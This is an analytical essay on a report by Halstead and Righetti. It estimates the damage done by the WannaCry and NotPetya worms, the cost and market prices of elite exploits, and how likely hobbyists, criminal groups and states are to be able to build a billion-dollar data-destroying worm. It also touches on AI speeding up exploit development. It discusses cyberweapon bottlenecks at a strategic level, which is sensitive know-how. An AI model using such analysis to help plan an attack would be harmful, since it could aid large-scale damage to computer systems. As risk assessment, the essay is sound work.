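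But Halstead and Righetti think the leaked exploits would have been useful for only about three months before most people had patched. WannaCry probably shortened this further by prompting people to install the update. The episode is therefore decent evidence that non-state attackers could not build such a worm within a month or two, but much weaker evidence about what they could do in a year. It is weaker still for organised criminals, who may have been able to build one but seen no profit in it.

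In May 2017, somebody released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two. Some observers considered it more complex than WannaCry. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within a few weeks, after the press noticed it. Nobody has established who developed it or how many people were involved.

Halstead and Righetti cite EternalRocks as evidence that exploits were the main obstacle, because a sophisticated worm appeared so soon after the leak. It does support that claim, but if a private individual developed it, it also undermines their other inference, that non-state attackers could not manage the remaining steps. At least one of them would have managed most of those steps within weeks and then chosen not to do harm. A state's hackers might equally have built the worm, in which case it is little evidence of what anyone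 else could do. Until we know who built it, the lack of a criminal WannaCry should count for somewhat less as evidence that non-state attackers lacked the ability.

### What the two worms cost

The best-known estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion. It comes from Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, and no calculation for it is public. Johansmeyer adopts it in *Rewriting History* as the most credible number available. He excludes a RAND team's range of $3 billion to $57 billion as too extreme, which leaves a range of $8 billion to $10 billion. The $8 billion figure comes from an off-the-cuff remark he made himself at an insurance workshop.

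Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate with a published method. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) identified eight companies outside Ukraine that NotPetya had hit directly, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk. The companies reported a total of $1.8 billion in losses, including lost or delayed sales and repair costs.

They then looked at the 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight companies, and compared each one's change in performance with that of unaffected firms in the same industry, country and size group. Suppliers showed no significant effect, but customers' operating profits as a share of their assets fell by a significant 1.3 percentage points. A conservative conversion into dollars gives a loss of $7.3 billion, which brings the total to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

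Halstead and Righetti describe the $7.3 billion as lost revenue in one place and lost profits in another. The method measures earnings, so the figure must be lost profits. That makes it more useful, because lost revenue would overstate the harm by ignoring the costs a firm saves when it loses a sale.

Even so, the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because competitors picked up some of the lost business and some sales were delayed rather than lost. If those competitors were in the comparison group, the method also counts their gains as part of the victims' losses. The estimate may be too low because it leaves out governments, hospitals and every firm in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti calculate that adding Ukraine, with an allowance for its lower incomes, would raise the total to about $17 billion.

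They also estimated NotPetya's total cost separately, starting from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that it cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million. That is about $1,100 for each of roughly 500,000 infections. They assumed that the cost of an infection rises in proportion to a country's income per person, so one in Germany costs 17 times as much as one in Ukraine. Adding up all the affected countries gives about $2.6 billion.

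The data are the weak point. The minister's claim can't be verified, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such numbers "rather arbitrary calculations" in the same article. The infection count comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from what he had seen while helping large companies recover. Halstead and Righetti sensibly give more weight to Crosignani and colleagues, and put the damage on the order of $10 billion. Both methods put NotPetya's damage well above $1 billion.

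WannaCry is much closer to the billion-dollar threshold. Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of its total cost, so they made two. For an upper bound, they assumed that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. For 230,000 infections, the total is about $4 billion. The true cost per infection was probably lower, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and some victims could recover their files.

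The other estimate scales up from England's National Health Service (NHS), one of the most prominent victims. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) put the cost to NHS hospitals at about £6 million. Halstead and Righetti use that figure and several subjective assumptions to infer a worldwide cost of about $1 billion. The British health department estimated the NHS's losses at £92 million, about fifteen times the Ghafur figure. If the world economy had lost as much relative to its size as the NHS did, the two British figures would imply global losses of $4.4 billion and $68 billion. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, since the NHS was hit unusually hard, but the gap between the results shows how imprecise the method is.

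A damage estimate of $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry is therefore plausible but uncertain, and its lower end is exactly at the billion-dollar threshold. A slightly more sceptical analyst could conclude that only one data-damaging worm has demonstrably caused a billion dollars of damage.

Halstead and Righetti suggest that these two worms may be the costliest cyberattacks ever. Johansmeyer, in *Surprising Stats*, denies that NotPetya was the costliest, and by his figures several worms from the early 2000s cost more. Which view is right depends on whether the early estimates are reliable, and there is little reason to trust them.

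### How much worse it could have been

Both worms could have done more damage. WannaCry ran at full speed for only seven hours, Russia aimed NotPetya at one country, and patches for both had been available for months. Halstead and Righetti therefore estimated what worst-case versions would have cost if released in 2017. They made three simple extrapolations and compared them with scenarios from Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

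| Estimate | Main assumptions | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A longer WannaCry outbreak | No computer has a patch; infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours; damage rises in proportion | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| A worldwide NotPetya, by output | The world loses 0.5% of its GDP, as Ukraine's finance minister said his country did | $408 billion |
| A worldwide NotPetya, by hardware | The world loses 5% of its 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
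| Lloyd's "Bashe" scenarios (2019) | Ransomware encrypts 30 to 73 million computers at 250,000 to 613,000 companies | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The hardware estimate seems to contain an arithmetic error. Five per cent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion. Both figures are low anyway because they exclude lost business.

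The extrapolation from WannaCry, by contrast, is too high. It projects 444 million infections after thirteen more hours, which is more than the number of vulnerable computers. Real outbreaks slow down well before that, because the worm increasingly runs into machines it has already infected. Halstead and Righetti expect the slowdown to become substantial once a third to a half of the vulnerable systems are infected. People also slow the spread by disconnecting their networks and installing patches. For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti consider damage above $200 billion less plausible.

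Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds much less damage. Cleaning 100 million machines costs less than a hundred times as much as cleaning one million, because the same methods work on all of them. Damage figures above $100 billion therefore look doubtful too, though Halstead and Righetti call the size of the adjustment a subjective guess.

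The Lloyd's scenarios avoid some of these problems because they estimate damage company by company. The malware affects an operating system that runs on 43% of the world's devices in the mildest scenario and 97% in the other two. Lloyd's estimates how many companies in each industry would be infected and how far the malware would spread inside each one. The estimated damage is about $2,600 to $2,800 per infected machine, compared with $17,000 for NotPetya. Most of the estimated damage in the scenarios is lost productivity and consumption, and ransoms account for only $1–2 billion.

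These scenarios rest on judgement as well. Lloyd's assumes that the worm typically infects 10–20% of the computers in a company, with an upper limit of around 40%, but NotPetya infected 90% of the machines at one Ukrainian bank and 70% of those at the country's post office. Lloyd's also doesn't explain the source of its figures for how long the disruption lasts, or exactly how it calculated the losses that spread to other firms. Johansmeyer is sceptical of such scenarios in general. He points to two others from Lloyd's, one of which reaches $3.5 trillion over five years, and argues that they rely too heavily on extrapolation because there is so little historical data.

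Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 could have caused about $100 billion of damage, roughly ten times as much as NotPetya and near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. That seems a fair order-of-magnitude estimate. The evidence against damage in the trillions of dollars is much stronger than the evidence for any particular lower figure.

The same worm would do less damage today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can recognise a worm by its behaviour even when the exploit is new. Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for the cost of a present-day attack and $10 billion as a lower bound. The lower bound is rather high, since it equals their estimate for the costliest worm on record and would exclude WannaCry. Their later risk calculations start from $1 billion instead.

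### How often it happens

Two data-damaging worms have each cost at least a billion dollars since 2009. Halstead and Righetti assume the chance of such an attack stayed constant between 2009 and 2025, and divide two attacks by sixteen years to get about 13% a year. (Counting both 2009 and 2025 gives seventeen years, and 12%.) The two worms together caused roughly $11 billion in damage, or about $700 million a year, which Halstead and Righetti round to the order of $1 billion.

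A rate based on two events is very uncertain. If such attacks occur independently and at a constant rate, two in sixteen years gives a 95% confidence interval from one every 66 years to about one every two years. But these two were not independent, because both relied on the same leak. Counting the leak as a single event lowers the rate to about 6% a year, though the next leak might also lead to more than one attack.

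The starting date matters less. Going back to 1998 adds ILOVEYOU and SirCam, which makes four attacks in 28 years, or 14% a year. But this rate holds only if the early dollar figures are reliable enough to put both worms above $1 billion.

The average damage is a less reliable guide than the frequency, because the record contains no worst case. For example, a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion worm would have added $1 billion to the expected annual damage, more than doubling it. There would still have been an 85% chance of no such worm in sixteen years.

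The same caution applies to non-state attackers, who launched none of the billion-dollar data-damaging worms since 2009. Even if their chance of launching one had been 17% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in sixteen years. The record suggests that such attacks by criminals or individuals are uncommon, but it can't rule them out. Whether they are possible depends on how hard the attack is to build.

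## What does it take to build a mass data-destroying attack?

To release a data-damaging worm, an attacker has to find a way into a very large number of computers, then write the rest of the worm and test it. Halstead and Righetti split this work into obtaining an elite exploit and everything else. They hypothesize that developing the exploit, including finding the flaw it uses, is substantially harder than all the other tasks combined. If so, anything that made elite exploits easy to develop would let many more attackers build a worm.

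Each property that makes an exploit elite helps a worm. The exploit works without any action by the victim, so the worm doesn't have to wait for people to make mistakes, and defenders can't stop it by warning users. The exploit also lets attackers run their own code on machines they had no prior access to, so the worm can both spread and do damage. Finally, it gives the worm at least an administrator's privileges. With only an ordinary user's privileges, a worm could encrypt that user's files but perhaps not the backups. The exploit in the CodeRed worm of 2001 had all these properties, but Halstead and Righetti don't count it as elite because it threatened only a few hundred thousand servers, far below their minimum of 10 million systems.

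### What EternalBlue cost

The NSA has never said what it spent on EternalBlue. To estimate the cost, Halstead and Righetti round the reported development time up to a full year, assume a salary of $130,000 per analyst, and multiply by 1.4 for overheads. Since the number of analysts is not public, they calculate the cost for one, three and five.

| Analysts | Work | Salaries | Total with overheads |
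|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 person-months | $130,000 | $182,000 |
| 3 | 36 person-months | $390,000 | $546,000 |
| 5 | 60 person-months | $650,000 | $910,000 |

These are 2012 dollars. In 2026 dollars the range is about $255,000 to $1.3 million.

The estimate leaves out training, equipment and failed searches. If the NSA had three teams looking for a flaw like this and only one succeeded, the exploit really cost about three times as much. An exploit like EternalBlue would probably also cost more today, because an attacker would need a chain of three or four exploits to gain the same control. If each link took as much work as EternalBlue did, which surely overstates the work, a chain of four would cost $1 million to $5 million in 2026 dollars.

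Halstead and Righetti give $100,000 to $1 million as a reasonable range for the price of an elite exploit, but elsewhere in the same report they put the upper end at $10 million. An OC3 operation has a budget of at most $1 million, so a criminal group running one could just afford an exploit priced at $1 million but would have only a tenth of the money for one priced at $10 million.

The cost of everything else is even less certain. North Korea's hackers were working on WannaCry at least three months before its release, and the US has indicted three of them. Halstead and Righetti assume that one to five people worked for three to five months, which gives 3 to 25 person-months, with 12 as the middle case. At the NSA's pay and overheads, that labor would cost about $45,000 to $380,000, though North Korea presumably pays less. The software cost very little, since comparable payloads now sell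 for about $1,000 and the other programs were free.

If we compare the low case for the exploit with the low case for the rest of the worm, and do the same for the middle and high cases, the exploit took between 2.4 and 4 times as much work. But the cases need not match. If one analyst worked on the exploit for a year and five hackers worked on the rest of the worm for five months, the exploit took 12 person-months and the rest took 25, so the hypothesis that the exploit was harder would be wrong. WannaCry was also full of errors, so a worm that worked properly would have taken longer. Halstead and Righetti say only that the timelines "weakly" suggest the exploit was harder, and even that may overstate the evidence.

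The scarcity of people with the skill is a better reason to believe in the bottleneck than the number of months the work takes. A competent programmer given five years might still not produce an exploit like EternalBlue. If the skill is that rare, exploits should be expensive.

### What buyers pay

Exploits trade in several markets, and the buyer gets something different in each.

| Market | What the buyer gets | Price |
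|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | A report of the flaw, so that the vendor can fix it | $100,000 to $1 million for the most powerful exploits; up to $2 million from Apple since October 2025 |
| Brokers, who mostly resell to governments | The exploit code | Offers of $1 million to $7 million |
| Spyware contracts | Use of a tool on a limited number of devices | $100,000 to $800,000 per device |

These figures come from Halstead and Righetti, except for Apple's new bounty. Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, plus bonuses, for exploit chains comparable to those in mercenary spyware. Few researchers earn close to that. Since 2020, Apple has paid just over $35 million to more than 800 people, an average of about $44,000, no doubt mostly for lesser flaws.

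The brokers' figures are also maximum offers. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised $20 million, according to SecurityWeek. In May 2026 Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, was offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Its highest offer in 2019 was $3 million. Exploits may have become harder to develop as security improved, but they may also be worth more now that people keep more of their money and business on their devices.

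*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, a 2026 review of the evidence on exploit prices, ranks brokers' price lists among the weakest evidence because an offer doesn't prove that anyone sold at that price. One of its better-documented sales is the $900,000 paid to the security firm Azimuth for unlocking the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI already had the phone, so this was not an elite exploit. The review also lists a $55 million contract between Saudi Arabia and the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group, but that figure comes from anonymous sources in a single news outlet.

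A contract of that size is at least plausible. A basic spyware package covers 10 to 20 devices, so it would cost $1 million to $16 million at the prices above. A vendor also sells the same product to many governments. Halstead and Righetti infer that the exploits alone are worth on the order of $10 million, but this is largely a guess because the customer's payment also covers the spyware.

Halstead and Righetti treat these prices as upper limits on the cost of development, presumably because nobody would plan to develop an exploit at a loss. That works for an exploit somebody has sold, but an offer that nobody accepts may mean the work costs more than the buyer will pay. In 2016 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, offered a first prize of $200,000 for an exploit chain that could break into Android phones when the hacker knew only the phone number and email address. The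 contest ran for six months and attracted no viable entries. Perhaps nobody could do it for $200,000, or perhaps those who could had buyers who would pay more.

Prices can also fall far below what an exploit is worth, because sellers cannot demonstrate much of it without giving it away. Claudia d'Antoine writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) that buyers generally cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it. Before leaking their stolen NSA tools in 2017, the Shadow Brokers tried to auction them for $560 million and received bids of about $1,000. The group had not revealed that it held EternalBlue, bidders could not be sure of receiving anything, and losing bidders would not get their money back. The bids are almost no evidence of what the tools had cost the NSA.

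### Would prices collapse?

High prices are better evidence that few people can make these exploits. Halstead and Righetti argue that if individual hackers could develop elite exploits, they would flood the market with them and prices would quickly collapse. Prices remain in the millions, so individual hackers probably can't develop them.

The low end of GovAI's estimate is 10,000 individual professionals. If 1% of them could each develop one elite exploit a year, they would supply 100 a year to a market where the main buyers are governments and their suppliers. Someone who spent a year on an exploit would probably accept a few hundred thousand dollars for it, and competition would push prices towards that level. It is therefore hard to believe that even 1% have the skill.

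But if only five of them had the skill, prices would hardly move, and one of the five might want to release a worm. The argument can show only that few individuals have the skill, not that none do. It also assumes that people with the skill can reach the buyers, but a broker has to trust a stranger, and some hackers won't deal with governments at any price.

Published prices may also lag behind what brokers actually pay. Operation Zero's chief executive told reporters that rival brokers were probably paying more than their public lists suggested, and the lists could be just as slow to show a fall in prices. Prices from before 2026 also can't reflect the latest AI models. In October The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that the security company XBOW had built a $250,000 exploit chain for the Chrome browser in six days.

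Prices on criminal forums are much lower. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that the security firm Kaspersky found an average price of $100,000 for exploits that run code remotely between January 2023 and September 2024. In May 2026 one seller asked $105,000 for an exploit of WordPress, which runs about 43% of all websites, and another $200,000 for an exploit of Microsoft's Exchange email server. Both listings appear in Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). If the advertisements were honest, criminals could buy something close to an elite exploit for a small fraction of Crowdfense's top price.

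Many of the sellers on these forums probably aren't honest. A seller with a working exploit of that quality could make far more from a broker, unless no broker would deal with them. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied forum advertisements from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026), which reports on that study, notes that only a quarter of the sellers claimed their tools worked on current software, and that nobody had independently confirmed what the tools could do. *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (CNews, 2026) reports that 77% of the flaws on offer were never publicly described. Either many of those flaws did not exist, or many real flaws are never disclosed.

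### Who built the known elite exploits

Elite exploits that have turned up in real attacks also give evidence of who can develop them. Halstead and Righetti found none by hobbyists or lone professionals. Their tally comes from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, which went through Project Zero's list of 287 zero-days that attackers had used since 2020 and picked out about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five from 2025. Nobody has validated the classification.

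| Year | Exploit | Target | Who built or used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | FORCEDENTRY | iPhones | NSO Group |
| 2021 | ProxyLogon | Microsoft Exchange servers | Orange Tsai's team found the flaws; a Chinese state-sponsored group used them |
| 2023 | BLASTPASS | iPhones | NSO Group |
| 2023 | Operation Triangulation | iPhones | An unidentified state |
| 2025 | Graphite chain | Apple's Messages app | Paragon, a spyware vendor |
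| 2025 | CoreAudio chain | Apple devices | No builder named |
| 2025 | WhatsApp chain | WhatsApp | No builder named |
| 2025 | Image-parsing exploit | Samsung phones | No builder named |
| 2025 | ToolShell | Microsoft SharePoint servers | Groups with links to China |

Halstead and Righetti attribute almost all the phone and messaging exploits to spyware vendors, but don't name a specific developer for three of them. They are also inconsistent about who developed ProxyLogon. In the main text they list Orange Tsai among the developers of elite exploits, but in the appendix they say that only spyware vendors and states developed them.

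The two server exploits probably shouldn't be on the list, because organisations run Exchange and SharePoint on far fewer than 10 million of their own servers. CodeRed failed the test for the same reason. That leaves three elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and four from 2025, all for phones or messaging apps. Halstead and Righetti doubt that a worm could spread far through a messaging app, because security systems would probably notice devices sending messages in bulk. So nothing on the list is clearly a successor to EternalBlue.

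The list is also incomplete. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. That is 268 in three years, nearly as many as Project Zero lists for all the years since 2020. Spies also try to keep their exploits secret, as the NSA did with EternalBlue for years. Criminals would find that harder, because people notice when their data disappears. The lack of any known criminal elite exploit is therefore better evidence than the list's total.

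The jump in 2025 is unlikely to be chance. If the nine exploits had been spread at random over six years, the chance of five or more in 2025 would have been only about 1%. More people may have been developing such exploits, or defenders may have become better at catching them. The AI model may also have judged recent cases differently from older ones.

### Software and whole operations

Most of the money spent on Stuxnet, the usual example of an expensive cyberattack, went on things that a data-damaging worm doesn't need. The malware and its exploits cost $3 million to $20 million, only 0.15% to 2% of the operation's total cost. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview by Righetti, the cyber-conflict researcher Max Smeets says much of the effort went into mapping the Iranian plant at Natanz and rebuilding its equipment with centrifuges that had belonged to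 Gaddafi, so that the US and Israel could test their code repeatedly. This took nuclear scientists as well as hackers.

Someone writing a worm for ordinary office computers can buy the test equipment in a shop. The software would probably also cost less than Stuxnet's, because Stuxnet used six or seven exploits and had to damage machinery without the Iranians realising why. Building WannaCry, including the EternalBlue exploit, would have cost an estimated $230,000 to $1.3 million in 2012 dollars, at American pay. If WannaCry did at least $1 billion of damage, that was hundreds or thousands of times the cost of building it.

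*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides what a state needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, so Smeets would object to any estimate that prices only the code. More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands, but relatively few have carried out disruptive or destructive operations. According to an American University review of his book *No Shortcuts*, Smeets considers people the most important element, because exploits and tools are only what skilled people use to do their jobs. Organisation can help or hinder those people. In an interview, he gives the example of commands that struggle to recruit, train and keep good staff because they are not allowed to operate in peacetime, even to spy.

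This claim differs from GovAI's but is compatible with it. Smeets explains why states struggle to build a force that can attack chosen targets on demand. A worm's author needs to succeed only once and doesn't have to choose the victims, so can manage with less infrastructure and a much simpler organisation. The author still needs skilled people to develop the exploit and test the worm.

### Whether weaker exploits would do

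The evidence so far suggests that elite exploits are hard to get, but it doesn't establish that a billion-dollar worm needs one. Expert reviewers of GovAI's report suggested several alternatives, including a worm that combines many weaker exploits, one that needs some action by users but still spreads widely, and one that changes its own code after release to get around defences. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an analysis of what gives exploits their value, argues that in attacks generally a zero-day is rarely the only way in, because attackers can also use known flaws, stolen passwords, a supplier's software or an insider.

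Past worms partly support this objection. By Halstead and Righetti's own classification, only five of the 17 major worms since 1999 used elite exploits: Nimda, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. ILOVEYOU and SirCam, the two early worms that damaged data, relied on people opening attachments. However, the last three major worms all used elite exploits, as one would expect if better email filters and faster patching had closed off the easier routes.

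NotPetya relied only partly on the NSA's exploits. It entered through a supplier's software and used passwords collected from other machines to reach computers that already had Microsoft's patch. Without the exploits it would have spread less, but it might still have done a great deal of damage. More recently, Scientific American reported that researchers working in an isolated environment had built a prototype AI-powered worm that doesn't depend on any single weakness.

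Halstead and Righetti accept that worms that don't need elite exploits might become possible before AI can develop such exploits, but they leave these worms for future research. If any alternative to an elite exploit works, more attackers could build a billion-dollar worm than could develop an elite exploit.

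## Which classes are judged capable, and how firm is the judgement?

Halstead and Righetti used the evidence on costs, prices and past attacks to estimate the probability that each class of attacker could build a data-damaging worm. They think the most capable states almost certainly could, and that hobbyists and lone professionals almost certainly could not. They are much less sure about criminal groups and the second tier of states. The reliability of their figures depends partly on who else supplied estimates and on the exact question asked.

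### Who answered

Besides making their own estimates, Halstead and Righetti ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. They invited 33 people, paid participants an average of about $700 each, and collected answers in two waves, the first in July and August 2025 and the second in December 2025 and January 2026. Thirteen superforecasters, people with high scores in past geopolitical forecasting tournaments, answered in each wave. Eight cybersecurity experts answered in the first wave, two of them completing a shorter version, but only four answered in the second.

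The capability figures all come from the second wave, in which Halstead and Righetti asked what attackers could do in twelve months rather than three. The expert medians from that wave are based on four people's answers. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were available and easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report, so these experts may not be typical of their profession.

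Respondents read a 16-page summary of an early draft. The summary left out the authors' estimates to avoid anchoring the responses. Respondents could not discuss their answers with each other or with the authors. Combining many people's guesses often improves accuracy because individual errors cancel out, but this works less well when everyone has read the same summary, because a mistake in it could push all the answers in the same direction.

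The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers eventually became known, but these forecasts can't be scored because nobody will find out whether a randomly chosen criminal group could have built a worm if it had tried.

### The estimates

Survey respondents gave separate estimates for developing an elite exploit and for everything else a worm needs. For everything else, they assumed the attacker already had an exploit, such as one published online. The table shows their median estimates of the chance that a random member of each class could do each part with twelve months of effort.

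| Class | Exploit: authors | Exploit: experts | Exploit: forecasters | Rest: authors | Rest: experts | Rest: forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| TA2 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| TA3 | 6% | 1% | 25% | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| TA4 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| TA5 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Multiplying the two parts gives what Halstead and Righetti call end-to-end capability. For TA3, the authors' figures give 6% × 33%, or about 2%.

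| Class | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| TA2 | 0.008% | About 0% | 0.035% |
| TA3 | 2% | 0.05% | 12.5% |
| TA4 | 33% | 15% | 67% |
| TA5 | 95% | 92% | 94% |

Halstead and Righetti describe the disagreement between themselves, the median expert and the median forecaster as relatively low. That is fair for the top and bottom of the table, but for TA3 the forecasters' result is 250 times the experts'. Both results fall outside Halstead and Righetti's own range for TA3's end-to-end capability, which is 0.1% to 5%. The forecasters' result for TA4 also falls outside their range of 5% to 60%. The expert and forecaster results are rough, since they are products of medians, but Halstead and Righetti's ranges still look too narrow.

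Halstead and Righetti's estimates for TA3 and TA4 exploits lie between those of the two survey groups because the two authors found the evidence on these classes ambiguous and moved their estimates roughly into line with the survey. They did the same for the remaining tasks in TA1 to TA3. For the middle classes, the table therefore contains only two independent sets of opinions, one of them from four people.

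A median of four answers is the midpoint of the middle two, so it can also be far from all four. Some experts gave TA4 states a 1–5% chance of developing elite exploits, while others gave them more than 50%. If the four split evenly, a median of 27% is about what we would expect, even though no expert gave an estimate near it.

### What the multiplication assumes

The end-to-end chance is the chance of developing an exploit multiplied by the chance that an attacker who developed one could also do the rest. For the second part, the survey asked instead about attackers who merely had access to an exploit. A group skilled enough to find such a flaw and write a reliable exploit for it could very probably write the rest of the worm, so the true end-to-end chance should be closer to the chance of developing the exploit alone. If every such group could do the rest, TA3's chance would rise from 2%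 to 6% on the authors' figures, from 12.5% to 25% on the forecasters', and from 0.05% to 1% on the experts'.

A smaller error works in the opposite direction. Respondents allowed a full year of effort for each part, but an attacker counts as capable only if it can finish the whole attack within a year. A team of ten can work on both parts at once, while a lone hacker has to do one after the other and may run out of time.

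Neither correction changes the conclusion for TA1, TA2 or TA5. For TA3, assuming independence may alone make the estimate several times too low.

### The most capable states

A TA5 state can spend up to a hundred times the highest estimate of an elite exploit's cost on a single operation. The United States has also shown that it can build such exploits. Halstead and Righetti credit it and its allies with EternalBlue and with elite exploits in Stuxnet and two espionage tools, Duqu and Flame. They add that TA5 states have built many effective worms for spying and sabotage.

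The evidence for the other members is less direct. Halstead and Righetti mainly assume that China's capabilities are comparable to America's, which is plausible given the size of its cyber forces. Russia's NotPetya was a sophisticated and well-tested worm, but it used exploits from the NSA leak. Halstead and Righetti treat North Korea's use of the same leak as a reason to doubt that it could develop its own exploits. They don't apply most of this doubt to Russia because they assume that all members of a class are equally capable, so Russia shares the 95% that American achievements largely justify.

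I would not expect many specialists to doubt that Russia has the skill.

Its hacking teams have far more people and money than the task needs. But the case that at least one TA5 state could launch a billion-dollar worm is much stronger than the case that all five could.

### Hobbyists and lone professionals

Halstead and Righetti's first argument against TA1 and TA2 actors is that they can't afford an elite exploit. Even the lowest cost estimate, $100,000, is 100 times a TA1 actor's budget and ten times a TA2 actor's.

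This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the cost is wages, and people working alone at home need not pay themselves. EternalBlue may have taken one analyst about a year, which is the time the survey allowed. (An OC2 operation lasts only several weeks, so respondents had to imagine lone professionals putting in roughly ten times the effort that defines their class.) The main thing lone professionals lack is skill.

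The absence of attacks is better evidence. It is weak evidence about attackers who would have held back anyway, but there are so many hobbyists and lone professionals that somebody in each class would probably have attacked if able. The authors and both survey groups put the chance of that at 85% a year or more for each class. Even if it were only 40%, a class whose members could all build such a worm would have had less than a 2% chance of producing no attack in the eight years from 2018 to 2025.

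A few exceptional individuals could still have the ability. Halstead and Righetti's 0.008% for TA2 is formally the chance that the whole class is capable, because they assume its members are all alike. If we instead read it as the share of members who are capable, it means about one to eight people in a class of 10,000 to 100,000. The forecasters' 0.035% would mean about four to 35. This reading seems more natural, and Halstead and Righetti use something like it in their hypothetical test of AI, where they assume only a quarter of TA2 actors have the ability.

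Eight years without such an attack are very weak evidence of what a group that small could do, because it may contain nobody who wants to release a worm. The evidence therefore supports a firm judgement that lone attackers in general could not do this before the AI models of 2026, and a weaker judgement that no lone attacker could have done it.

### Criminal groups

The same comparison of budgets with costs suggests that TA3 is capable. Halstead and Righetti say that a group with ten experienced hackers and $1 million probably has the budget to develop an elite exploit. It also seems to have enough labour, since ten people working for the survey's twelve months provide 120 person-months. EternalBlue took an estimated 12 to 60 person-months and the rest of WannaCry 3 to 25, so even the highest total, 85, is within the group's capacity. A modern chain of four exploits, each as laborious as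 EternalBlue, would take 48 to 240 person-months for the exploits alone, so the group might or might not have enough labour to build one.

An estimate as low as 6% must therefore rest on something other than resources. It may be that ten experienced hackers usually don't include anyone with the rare skill of writing such exploits. RAND advises companies defending against OC3 attackers to assume that these attackers may have zero-days, but also notes that flaws in widely used software are more sought after and harder to find. A gang might have a zero-day in some company's file-transfer program and still be far from having one that works on 10 million computers.

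Organisation is another possible obstacle. A criminal group funded by ransoms has to keep its best people working for a year on something that may fail, when those people could probably earn well by selling exploits to a broker. Halstead and Righetti also argue that states would not pay millions for exploits that were easy to develop. This is only modest evidence about criminals, since a state might buy an exploit to have it sooner.

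Two historical cases count in TA3's favour. One is Conficker, a criminal group's worm that used an elite exploit, but Microsoft had patched the flaw about a month before the worm appeared, so its makers did not have to discover it. They showed that criminals could build a worm around a known flaw when defences were weaker than they are today.

The other case is the spyware firm NSO Group, which develops elite exploits and could belong in TA3 or TA4. If it belongs in TA3, Halstead and Righetti's 6% estimate for that class makes little sense. When all members of a class are equally capable, one member's success proves that every member can succeed, so the chance should be close to 100%. If NSO belongs in TA4, it should raise the estimate for that class. The judgement therefore depends heavily on how a few unusual organisations are classified.

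A single number is an especially poor summary of TA3. RAND calls OC3 more diverse than its other levels, and the TA3 examples range from ransomware gangs to terrorists and industrial spies. A respondent who pictured a terrorist organisation might reasonably say 1%, and one who pictured a spyware firm might say 25% or more, even if they agreed about each group.

Nor does the absence of attacks settle much here, because criminal groups may have held back by choice, as the makers of Conficker did.

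If we again treat the end-to-end estimates as shares, and accept that there are 100 to 1,000 TA3 groups, the experts' estimate implies that probably none of them could build the worm. Halstead and Righetti's estimate implies that between two and 20 could, and the forecasters' implies between 12 and 125. Halstead and Righetti say they have low confidence in their own estimate, and the evidence gives no good reason to prefer any of the three.

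### The second tier of states

Halstead and Righetti accept that TA4 states, with 100 professionals and $10 million, seem to have enough resources to develop elite exploits. Their main reason for doubt is that North Korea built WannaCry around a leaked exploit, which suggests that it had none of its own. They add that Google has caught North Korean hackers using zero-days, but know of none that was elite.

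Both observations are consistent with North Korea having elite exploits and saving them for spying. North Korea may also have improved a great deal since 2017, so its choice of exploit that year is better evidence of what it had then than of what it could develop now.

How much we should infer from the lack of further worms depends on how willing TA4 states are to release them, which is very uncertain. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that these states have been able to do so since 2018, and then observe eight years without an attack. If a capable TA4 class would attack with a probability of 4% a year, the authors' estimate, the chance that it is capable falls only to 42%. That chance falls to 17% using the forecasters' estimate of 18% a year, and to about 0.1% using the experts' estimate of 57%.

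The estimate for the class also relies heavily on North Korea. GovAI's survey puts the number of TA4 actors at 10 to 50, and RAND's description of OC4 covers many intelligence agencies. Some of those agencies may be much better than North Korea's at developing exploits, and others much worse.

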